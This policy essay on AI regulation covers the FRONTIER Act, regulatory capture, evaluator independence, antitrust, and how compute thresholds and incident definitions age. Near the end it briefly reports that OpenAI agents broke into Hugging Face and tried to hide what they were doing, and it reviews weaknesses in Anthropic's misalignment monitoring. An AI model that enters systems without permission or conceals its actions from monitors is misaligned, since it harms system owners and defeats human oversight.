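Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, doubts that private testers can replace the government because they lack the capacity and the security clearances, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His point about clearances is persuasive for nuclear and biological weapons, where some of the relevant knowledge is secret, but less so for checking a company's internal controls, which mostly requires access to the company.

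### Acting before the harm

A government that holds powers in reserve needs a trigger that activates them before harm occurs. The FRONTIER Act has a trigger, but it may activate them too late. Suppose a verifier finds that a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons are inadequate and recommends a stricter filter. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do, and replies that it will fix the problem in the next version. The verifier then has seven days to give its opinion that this isn't enough, and the developer must send that opinion to the Under Secretary.

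At that point the July text sets no penalty for refusing the correction. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, which could embarrass it and might help someone sue it later. The Under Secretary could perhaps require some corrections through regulations. But the bill's one express power to stop a model applies only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. Fathom is a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his proposal. It supports the bill but asks for tools to let the government act on such gaps earlier (Fathom, 2026).

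The emergency power may be broader than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, the definitions require the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. So the Secretary could act early, even against a model still in training. A court might well read "imminent" more narrowly, and a developer would certainly argue for that reading. Congress could resolve this by specifying what evidence justifies an order, such as a failed test for a particular capability or a verifier's finding that the developer has not corrected a serious fault.

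Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release for a 30-day review, which the government could extend by another 30 days. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment, but if the government missed its deadline, they could release the model. A planned release is a much more dependable trigger for review than a finding of imminent risk, but the requirement is close to the central licensing that private verification was meant to avoid.

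The choice matters most for open-weight models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may publish its report on a new model the same day it releases the model. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment when one of the largest developers decides to publish a model's weights, but the bill doesn't make the developer wait for the result. An emergency order issued the week after release could bind the developer and anyone working with it, but couldn't recall the weights.

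## Would companies capture AI regulation?

Emergency powers protect the public only if the officials who hold them are willing to use them against the industry they oversee. Many economists doubt that officials will be, citing regulatory capture. Critics had already accused Anthropic of seeking such capture before September 2026, when Amodei's call for limits on how fast companies develop AI provoked new accusations.

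### How an industry captures its regulator

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries generally seek regulation and that it mainly benefits them, because the gains go to a few companies while the costs are spread across many people. Suppose a rule raises prices by $1 a year for 100 million customers, and five companies split the extra $100 million equally. Each company gains $20 million a year, which pays for plenty of lobbying. Customers have little reason to fight over a dollar, and most will never hear of the rule.

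Stigler thought an industry would usually rather have barriers to entry than a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new companies that take a share of it. His evidence included the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks were a fairly new competitor to the railways, which wanted low limits. Farmers wanted high ones because they used trucks to carry their produce. Stigler found higher limits in states where farmers had more trucks, and in states where trucks threatened the railways less because rail freight travelled longer distances. He also found higher limits in states with better roads. That result fits an honest motive too, since heavy trucks do more damage to poor roads.

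He also compared occupations that states licensed with ones they didn't. Members of the licensed occupations earned more, and fewer of them worked for businesses, which would have had a reason to resist licensing. The pattern fits his theory, although licensing itself may have raised some of these incomes.

An industry often has allies with better motives. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle discussed laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support them on moral grounds, and bootleggers profit because the legal shops are closed. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, while the bootleggers quietly contribute money to the political effort.

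Support from people who would profit from a rule doesn't make its principled supporters wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at the rule's form. In the 1970s, American environmental groups and eastern coal producers both backed a requirement that new coal-fired power stations, even those burning cleaner western coal, install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. A plain limit on emissions could have cleaned the air more cheaply, but it would not have protected the eastern mines.

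In their 1991 article *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole explained capture as a problem of information. In their model, a company knows its own costs, an agency sometimes discovers them, and Congress relies on what the agency reports. The company gains if the agency keeps quiet, so it will offer officials something in return, such as the prospect of a job.

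With AI, the hidden fact could be a test result. If a bad result would force a developer to install a $50 million safeguard, the developer would gain by spending anything less than $50 million to keep officials from reporting it. Congress can reward officials for reporting, or it can make their silence less valuable to the developer. If several examiners had access to the same results, one examiner's silence would be worth almost nothing to the developer, because another examiner could still report them.

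### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The favourite historical example is the US Civil Aeronautics Board. Under a 1938 law, a new airline needed a certificate from the Board to carry passengers between states, and the Board also controlled routes and fares. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out that in 40 years the Board never approved a new trunk carrier, or major long-distance airline. Stigler cited the same record. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the Board's control and charged roughly half as much as regulated airlines over similar distances.

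But the capture didn't last. The economist Alfred Kahn became chairman in 1977 and began opening the industry to competition. Congress ended the controls on entry and fares with a 1978 law that most large airlines had opposed, and it closed the Board at the end of 1984. Stigler's theory doesn't easily explain why a well-organised industry lost.

Congress kept the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and airlines for safety. Amodei's June proposal for AI took the FAA as its model, which weakens the comparison between AI regulation and the Board. The Board could reject an applicant if it decided that passengers didn't need another airline, whereas the FAA judges whether the airline is safe. A safety regulator can still keep rivals out with needlessly expensive requirements, but it has no general power to decide that a market has enough competitors.

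In the FAA's best-known failure, Boeing benefited from light scrutiny rather than from strict rules for newcomers. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

### Strict rules, weak rules and the burden of proof

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that people often allege capture without proving it. It defines capture as an industry deliberately shifting regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A critic therefore has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry caused the move. A company's support for a rule is weak evidence of capture, since a rule that serves the public may also suit the company.

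Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. If it is strong, the public would be better off with no regulation. If it is weak, industry influence makes the regulation worse but the public still gains from having it, which is a reason to repair the regulator rather than abolish it. Their book includes examples of repairs that have helped, such as public offices that represent consumers before state insurance regulators.

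Established companies may want strict rules that their rivals can't afford, as the trunk airlines did, or weak rules that leave them alone, as Boeing did. Companies that want protection from rivals would probably ask for licences, expensive requirements and few exemptions for small firms. Those that want to be left alone would probably ask for voluntary standards, wide exemptions and a federal law that overrides stricter state ones. Deregulation would remedy capture by companies seeking protection, but it would give the others what they wanted.

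### What studies of AI lobbying have found

Published research on the capture of AI regulation mostly concerns weak rules. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts on AI policy, including current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. Most interviewees worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Most also thought companies had not yet captured American AI policy.

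Companies' use of regulation to affect competition came up in only three interviews. One interviewee said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Another thought AI companies weren't trying to build such barriers because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully. They have since done so, which makes the finding a poor guide to what they want now.

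The interviewees thought companies influenced regulation mainly by shaping the discussion. Agenda-setting came up as an important channel in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13, but donations and gifts in only four. A company can set the agenda by publishing a voluntary safety policy and encouraging legislators to copy it. California and New York later passed laws requiring developers to write and follow their own safety frameworks. These laws are consistent with agenda-setting, but legislators who doubted their own expertise might have made the same choice without any pressure.

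New companies can seek special treatment too. Two interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who became involved with the start-up Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company.

Wei and colleagues didn't approach anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose models. No general-purpose AI rules were yet in force in the United States, Britain or the EU, so the interviews record informed expectations rather than observed results.

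In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture, searched 100 news articles for them, and recorded 249 instances. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 percent of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15 percent. Companies seeking weak rules would probably make these arguments.

The counts depend heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. They took 25 from a collection they had built from their own reading and 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first set but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles. The labels also required a lot of judgment. Before discussing their differences, the two people who read each article chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common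 for 35.

Some items on the list aren't capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. A company that ignores copyright law may be behaving badly, but that doesn't make a regulator serve its interests. The list also has no separate entry for lobbying for strict rules to exclude rivals, so the study was unlikely to find much of it. Birhane and colleagues say they didn't try to measure how much capture occurs, so their work is more useful as a catalogue of methods than as an estimate of how often companies succeed.

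*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested the narrower idea that companies gain control by overwhelming officials with technical information. Federal agencies usually have to invite public comments before they make a rule. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

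Businesses submitted 709 of the comments, more than any other group, but they supplied comparatively little evidence. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses also weren't unusually likely to cite themselves. Thirty-eight commenters produced 55 percent of all the self-citations, and only 10 of them were businesses.

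These results are evidence against only one route to capture, and only in public comments. A company that can meet officials privately has little need to put its best evidence in a public comment. Companies may also leave the detailed argument to trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate that businesses did. Because many of the proposals have not led to rules, Tran and colleagues couldn't test whether the comments changed anything.

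Political spending is a rougher indication of what the industry wants. Birhane and colleagues note that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have backed a campaign to spend tens of millions of dollars promoting industry-friendly policies. Overall, the evidence suggests that most of the industry's effort has gone into keeping rules weak. But a particular company could still have the other motive, and critics see it in Anthropic.

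### When compliance costs protect large companies

Townhall argues that audits favour large companies because an audit costs a small company about as much as a large one. The arithmetic supports this if every company has to comply. If safety rules cost each developer $20 million a year, a company with $68 billion in annual revenue would spend about 0.03 percent of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 20 percent. The larger company might support the rules even if they did nothing for safety.

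Exempting small companies changes the result. The table applies the $500 million annual revenue cut-off used by California and New York to the $20 million cost.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with an exemption up to $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $68 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| $501 million | 4% | 4% |
| $499 million | 4% | Nothing |
| $100 million | 20% | Nothing |

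The exemption removes the burden from the smallest company and leaves the largest company's burden unchanged. The company just above the threshold is now worst off, because it pays 4 percent while a slightly smaller rival pays nothing. Legislators could reduce this disadvantage by phasing duties in as revenue grows.

Comparing compliance costs with revenue can also overstate the burden. A young company may earn $100 million and spend ten times that much of its investors' money. The FRONTIER Act's middle tier could cover such a company, but only if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Three years of compliance would cost $60 million, or at most 6 percent of that spending. This would be an annoyance, but the cost of computing power would be a far greater barrier to competitors.

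Exemptions can also shrink over time. Ball warns that a threshold set at today's frontier will cover many more models as the technology advances, and eventually the smaller firms least able to comply. A law that used only a compute threshold would be especially vulnerable. A revenue test protects small firms better, because cheaper computing doesn't by itself raise their revenue.

A rule can also exclude a competitor without costing much. Suppose the law required every developer to watch for dangerous requests from its users. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do this, but the developer of an open-weight model usually can't, because other people run the model on their own computers. The rule would favour Anthropic and OpenAI over developers of open-weight models, and an exemption for small companies wouldn't help Meta. Such a rule might still be justified if the danger were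 great enough. But when a company proposes a duty that only its own kind of business can perform, legislators should ask whether another rule would keep people just as safe.

Townhall prefers liability, arguing that it grows with what a product does and so would cost Anthropic more than a start-up. That is a good argument when the developer could pay for the harm, but liability deters too little when the damage would exceed the company's assets.

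### Sacks's charge against Amodei

When Amodei proposed mandatory testing in June, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would say Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that the company's support for regulation had already led to charges of regulatory capture.

The best-known attack came the day after that essay, from David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology. In a post that Townhall (2026) reproduces, he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so if their unreleased models frighten them, they can simply slow down. He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they could form a cartel, and to replace product liability with an approval process. He also objected to letting the two companies' preferred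 evaluators police competitors that weren't at the frontier. If the companies made regulation a condition of slowing down, he said, people would know it was a bid for capture.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* develops the argument with two historical parallels. During the Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed government-backed trade associations for companies with at least 50 employees to keep prices up. Railway cartels lobbied for a requirement to publish their rates, which let them catch members who secretly undercut the agreed price. On this view, embedded evaluators would similarly check that no AI company was racing ahead, so the companies could spend less on training without fear that a competitor would overtake them.

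The companies might well save money this way, and that shouldn't be ignored. But they would save it whether or not the danger was real, so the saving can't show why Amodei wants the slowdown. Two companies that sincerely feared an accident would also each want proof that the other was keeping its word.

The details of a rule are better evidence of regulatory capture than anyone's motives. According to Townhall, the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If a waiting period of 60 to 90 days applied only to the leading companies, their followers could close much of that gap, so a cartel of leaders would have little reason to want it. If every company had to wait once it reached the same level of capability, the rule would tend to preserve the companies' current ranking. If the rule imposed duties meant for frontier companies on those well behind the frontier, Sacks's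 suspicion would be much better founded.

Companies told to "just slow down" can reply that doing so alone would lose them customers to those that don't. Anthropic has taken some steps alone, including delaying its next training run. Amodei argues for legislation because it would also bind developers unwilling to cooperate. Sacks answers that customers already punish unreliable models, and that a damaging cyberattack would expose a developer to enormous liability. His answer is persuasive for faults that customers notice and harms that courts can compensate, but customers don't notice a small chance of catastrophe, and courts couldn't compensate for the catastrophe if it happened.

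His complaint about liability doesn't fit what Amodei has proposed. As Townhall observes, the September essay didn't discuss product liability, and the November one proposed keeping it.

Others distrust Amodei for nearly the opposite reason. Karpf asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and he blames unrestrained companies for the race for market share. Unlike Sacks, who fears that Anthropic will obtain regulation, Karpf fears that the company will design it. Wei and colleagues caution that companies and investors often make self-serving accusations of capture. Many of Anthropic's competitors would profit if its proposals were defeated.

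### Whether the evaluators are independent

Sacks also said that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. Amodei had named METR as an example of the embedded evaluators he wanted, so the charge bears on whether his plan could work.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

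The claims about money are harder to assess. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes an allegation, which Protos did not check, that METR ultimately depends on the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation holds Anthropic shares. METR says it refuses funding from AI laboratories, though the laboratories give it free use of their models for testing.

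Anthropic replied in October with the terms of METR's access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees now have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and model design details.

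METR has used its freedom to publish criticism that a fully captured evaluator would be unlikely to write. In a review of an Anthropic risk report the same month, it agreed that the current risk was probably low but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

SE Gyges's other objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. This objection is more serious, because METR can't answer it by behaving well. Amodei likens embedded evaluators to the officials who supervise banks from inside, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

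Another problem with evaluators that companies hire is that they are paid by the companies they evaluate. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, under a contract that The American Conservative puts at $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

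These weaknesses are a reason to pass a law, though Sacks uses them to argue against one. Without a law, developers will keep choosing their own evaluators. Legislation could guarantee evaluators access that a company couldn't withdraw, pay them from a common fund, and bar people with close personal or financial ties to the company from evaluating it.

### The antitrust lawsuit

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Amodei wrote in September that the government might need to issue a "narrow waiver" so that companies could hold certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin the work.

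On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would reduce the value of a subscription (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Their main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his essay appeared.

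The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but they object to companies agreeing to hold back together, which they call a shortcut (Huamani, 2026, in a longer version of *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object if the companies ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

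The case was still going in mid-November, when the judge refused SpaceXAI's request to separate the claims against it, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, not just that they expressed similar opinions in public. So far, the public statements look more like support for a proposal than a commitment to a particular delay.

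If the companies did agree on a delay, a safety motive might not be a legal defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that forbade engineers to compete on price. The society had argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court held that competitors can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

This makes Sacks's advice hard to follow. He told the companies to stop asking for relief from antitrust law, but also said that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it. The plaintiffs say that kind of agreement is illegal.

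A government could let companies exchange information about dangerous behaviour in their models without letting them set release dates together. Ball thinks an intermediary could pass on this information with less antitrust risk, and notes that an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, has begun to do so. A statute would be a better way to limit the pace of development. Companies would still lobby over its contents, but legislators would set the limits in public and could change them, whereas customers could not change a private agreement between companies.

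### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, a month after the September essay, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates complained that Anthropic's bill was weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not have needed a licence. To block a model, the government would have had to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In June, Amodei had wanted the government to be able to block any model whose tests showed an unacceptable risk. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would license its verifiers and let the Secretary of Commerce issue a temporary order before any hearing. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. The company called that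 wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The draft weakens the accusation that Anthropic wants strict rules to crush its rivals. A company with that aim would hardly make models so difficult to block or let unlicensed evaluators check them. The draft looks more like an attempt to keep regulation light. It is also consistent with Wei and colleagues' remark that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private.

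A more charitable explanation is that Anthropic asked for what it thought a Republican Congress would pass, in which case a weak bill could still have been better than no bill. In his November essay, Amodei proposes letting states keep stricter laws, so the company's public position on that point is now clear. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic changed its position because of the publicity or had always intended this. Either way, a bill that a company drafts in private needs scrutiny for missing powers as much as for excessive ones.

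### Pressure from threatened professions

Special interests other than AI companies might also capture an AI regulator. Ball thinks technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, and he is at least as worried about the people whose work AI could replace. He lists teachers' institutions, the healthcare industry, financial firms, lawyers and media companies, which together have far more political influence than a handful of AI developers.

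These groups could use a central regulator to slow AI down or make it less useful. For example, they might ask for a rule requiring a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with professional work. Ball cites a Nevada bill as an example. Suppose a model can draft a good reply to a tenant's eviction notice for almost nothing. If a lawyer has to approve the draft, the tenant may have to pay a lawyer's fee or go without help. Some of these reviews would catch dangerous mistakes, particularly in medicine, but a profession that collects fees for reviews is a poor judge of which ones are necessary.

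Stigler's evidence supports this concern better than it supports the case against Anthropic. The railways were an old industry trying to restrict a new competitor, and the licensed occupations were protecting themselves from people who would have done the same work without a licence.

The risk of capture depends on how much the regulator controls. An agency that could set conditions on every use of AI would attract lobbyists from every profession that AI threatens. Lawyers and teachers would have little to gain from lobbying an agency that dealt only with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, but AI companies would still have strong reasons to lobby it.

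## Can regulators know enough to write good rules?

Officials who resist every lobbyist could still write bad rules if they don't understand the technology. People who raise this objection to AI regulation often treat three different arguments as one. Friedrich Hayek argued that no central authority can collect knowledge scattered among millions of people. David Collingridge argued that people can't foresee a technology's harms while it is still easy to change. The third argument, known as the pacing problem, is that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. These problems need different remedies, and the arguments don't apply equally well to frontier AI.

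### Hayek and scattered knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek attacked central economic planning. He pointed out that much useful knowledge is local and temporary, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Nobody could send all of it to a planner, because there is too much, it keeps changing, and people often can't express it as statistics. Prices let people act on it anyway. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers on another continent use less tin without knowing why the price rose.

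Regulators' limited knowledge is a good argument against detailed rules on how people use AI. A hospital and a law firm know different things about where a model saves time and where its mistakes are serious. An official who wrote one rule for both would miss most of what they know.

The argument that regulators know too little is weaker for catastrophic risk from frontier models. A few companies hold most of the relevant test results, training records and incident logs, so an official needs information from a handful of firms rather than millions of people. But those firms may not share what they know, and Laffont and Tirole treated this kind of information gap as a route to regulatory capture.

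Market prices don't supply this missing knowledge. Customers compare models by capability and price. Weaker safeguards against helping with a biological weapon don't make a model less useful to an honest customer, so its price doesn't fall. Share prices could reflect a little of the risk, since a disaster might bankrupt the developer, but they wouldn't reflect harm beyond the company's value, because investors can't lose more than that.

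Some knowledge about AI risk is scattered, because outsiders discover many of the tricks that defeat a model's safeguards. A central body might handle this knowledge better than a market, since no single developer could see the whole pattern and prices would not reveal it. Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that a trick that works on one company's system may work on similar systems elsewhere before any company's internal review can respond. He proposes a government clearinghouse that would pass reports of such dangers to specialist groups able to act on them.

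Hayek also assumed that somebody has the knowledge, but with frontier AI often nobody does. Ball, who shares Hayek's suspicion of central regulators, accepts that researchers don't fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. Even an official who had read all of the companies' files wouldn't know whether the next model would be safe.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge wrote about this lack of knowledge in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that when a technology is young, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. By the time they can see the harms, so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

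Opponents of regulation tend to cite the dilemma only as a reason to distrust early rules, but it is equally a reason not to wait. Collingridge advised relying less on forecasts and preferring decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. Wildavsky would have agreed with much of that, but the same advice can also justify restricting a technology if letting it spread is a decision that people can't correct.

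Governments have a poor record of anticipating technology. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to curb home copying by requiring digital audio recorders to limit the copies they made. Personal computers made most of the act obsolete almost as soon as it passed. Winter and Bullock think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet looks better in hindsight.

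How quickly AI becomes hard to change depends partly on how a company releases it. A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can alter the model after release and will probably replace it within months, so officials can apply what they learn from one model to the next. Publishing the weights, however, is irreversible from the first day. The dilemma is therefore severe for open-weight models and milder for hosted ones, although businesses that build their work around a hosted model will also resist losing it.

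Rules can become entrenched too, and Winter and Bullock observe that regulatory regimes are often harder to change than people expect. A company that has spent millions on meeting a requirement may defend it, because new competitors would have to spend the money as well. By Collingridge's reasoning, a legislature that regulates early should choose rules that are easy to repeal or that expire on a set date.

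### The pacing problem

Suppose officials understood today's models perfectly. They could still fail, because by the time a law took effect, companies would be selling different models.

The EU's AI Act shows how a technology can change while regulators are still writing the rules for it. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during negotiations, and the negotiators added duties for general-purpose models. Those duties began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal.

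The problem may be getting worse. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It found that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. At that pace, models would change as much in the two years it might take to pass a law as they previously did in four. People also tend to underestimate this kind of growth. Winter and Bullock note that the International Energy Agency predicted for more than a decade that solar power's growth would level off or fall, while the industry grew by roughly 25 percent a year.

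Rapid progress in AI causes the most trouble for technically detailed rules. A list of required tests may be out of date in a year, whereas a duty to publish and follow a safety framework can outlast many generations of models. But someone still has to decide what a general duty requires of each new model, so the company, auditor or court that applies the rule needs the knowledge that the legislature would otherwise have needed.

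### How compute thresholds age

Compute thresholds are the clearest case of legislators trying to write a rule despite knowing little. They couldn't define a dangerous model, but they knew that models had become more capable as developers used more computation to train them. Developers can also estimate the amount of computation before training starts, but not the model's abilities.

Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, test it against deliberate attacks and report serious incidents, though it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can change the threshold, and can also designate a model below it for other reasons, such as a large number of users.

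President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act adopted the 10^26 threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

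Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, soon made these rules less reliable. Developers make these models by applying large-scale reinforcement learning to a pretrained model. Ball says that many thresholds set before reasoning models appeared would have missed ones that were plainly at the frontier. The thresholds were based on the assumption that ability would rise in step with training, but a relatively small amount of extra training had produced a large gain in ability. California and New York count the extra training, which helps as developers do more of it, but they don't count the computing power a model uses while answering, which is the gap Ball and Ramakrishnan identified.

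Thresholds also become outdated as developers learn to achieve the same abilities with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of 27 in three years. A developer could then match a model that had taken 10^26 operations with about 3.7 × 10^24, which is below both the American thresholds and the European one.

Taken literally, Ball's April 2025 figure of 400 percent a year for gains in algorithmic efficiency means that achieving the same result takes one-fifth of the computation it took a year earlier.

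| Time since the original model | Operations needed to match it, threefold fall a year | Operations needed to match it, fivefold fall a year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^23 |

After about 25 months at the slower rate, or about 17 at Ball's, a developer could match the original model without crossing the EU's threshold.

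Even Ball's figure may now be too low. METR found that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed. If efficiency gains have accelerated by the same amount, a threshold would become as outdated in 18 months as it used to in three years. But METR's finding doesn't by itself show how much efficiency gains have accelerated, because benchmark scores also rise when companies use more computation.

How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. If legislators want to cover every model with a dangerous ability, a fixed number fails within a few years, because newer models below it will have that ability. If they want to find the companies at the frontier, they don't need to cover a 2029 model that only matches one from 2026, and officials should already know what such a model can do. A fixed number fails for this purpose too, because it comes to cover the smaller firms that Ball worried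 about. Legislators would have to lower the number for the first purpose and raise it for the second, so no single threshold can serve both for long.

Mehta proposes a more elaborate measure. He multiplies a model's training computation by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model acts and one for how many users and other systems it can affect. A model trained with 10^26 operations that had half the autonomy of the most autonomous system and a tenth of the reach of the most widely used would score 5 × 10^24. This is a better guide to how much harm the model could do, but somebody has to estimate both factors, and the great advantage of counting operations was that it required no such judgments. Mehta also sets a minimum reach for highly capable models, because otherwise a model sealed in a test environment would score almost nothing. The break-in at Hugging Face shows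 why this minimum is useful, since OpenAI had meant to isolate those agents too.

### A definition written for something else

Before officials can learn from accidents, the law has to say which accidents companies must report. The AI Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads to one of several harms:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
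- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition suits the products the Act was first written to cover, such as medical devices and hiring software. But under the Act, a general-purpose model is something developers build systems from, not a "system" itself. When negotiators added duties for these models, they required developers to report serious incidents but kept the definition written for systems.

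The Hugging Face incident shows how hard it is to define which incidents companies must report. A lawyer could plausibly argue that it wasn't a serious incident, because it hurt nobody, did minimal damage, and involved a website that hosts AI models, which isn't obviously critical infrastructure. Yet outsiders learned more about AI risk from it than from most events that clearly qualify. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, finalised in July 2025, partly fills this gap. Companies that sign it agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, but signing is voluntary.

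California's legislators wrote their definition later and specifically for frontier models, but it has a similar weakness. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they were doing, so their behavior might qualify, but OpenAI would have decided that itself.

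Legislators could now easily write a better rule, one that requires a report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, even if it does no harm. Hardly anyone would have thought of that in 2021. Mehta accepts that any fixed list of reportable events will become outdated, so he would have officials review theirs at least once a year and add new categories in an emergency.

### What outsiders can find out

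Most of what officials and the public know about frontier models comes from the companies that build them. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covers February to July, is 186 pages long. METR's October review of the report is a useful test of how much a competent outsider can learn from it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which includes material missing from the public one. They accepted the company's verdict of low risk mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their reason for agreeing matters to anyone writing rules, because companies are working to make models more capable.

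Jurkovic and colleagues based part of their judgment on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report. These examples led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. An official who read only the public version would therefore have been too reassured. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers say they didn't change any of their conclusions during the publication process.

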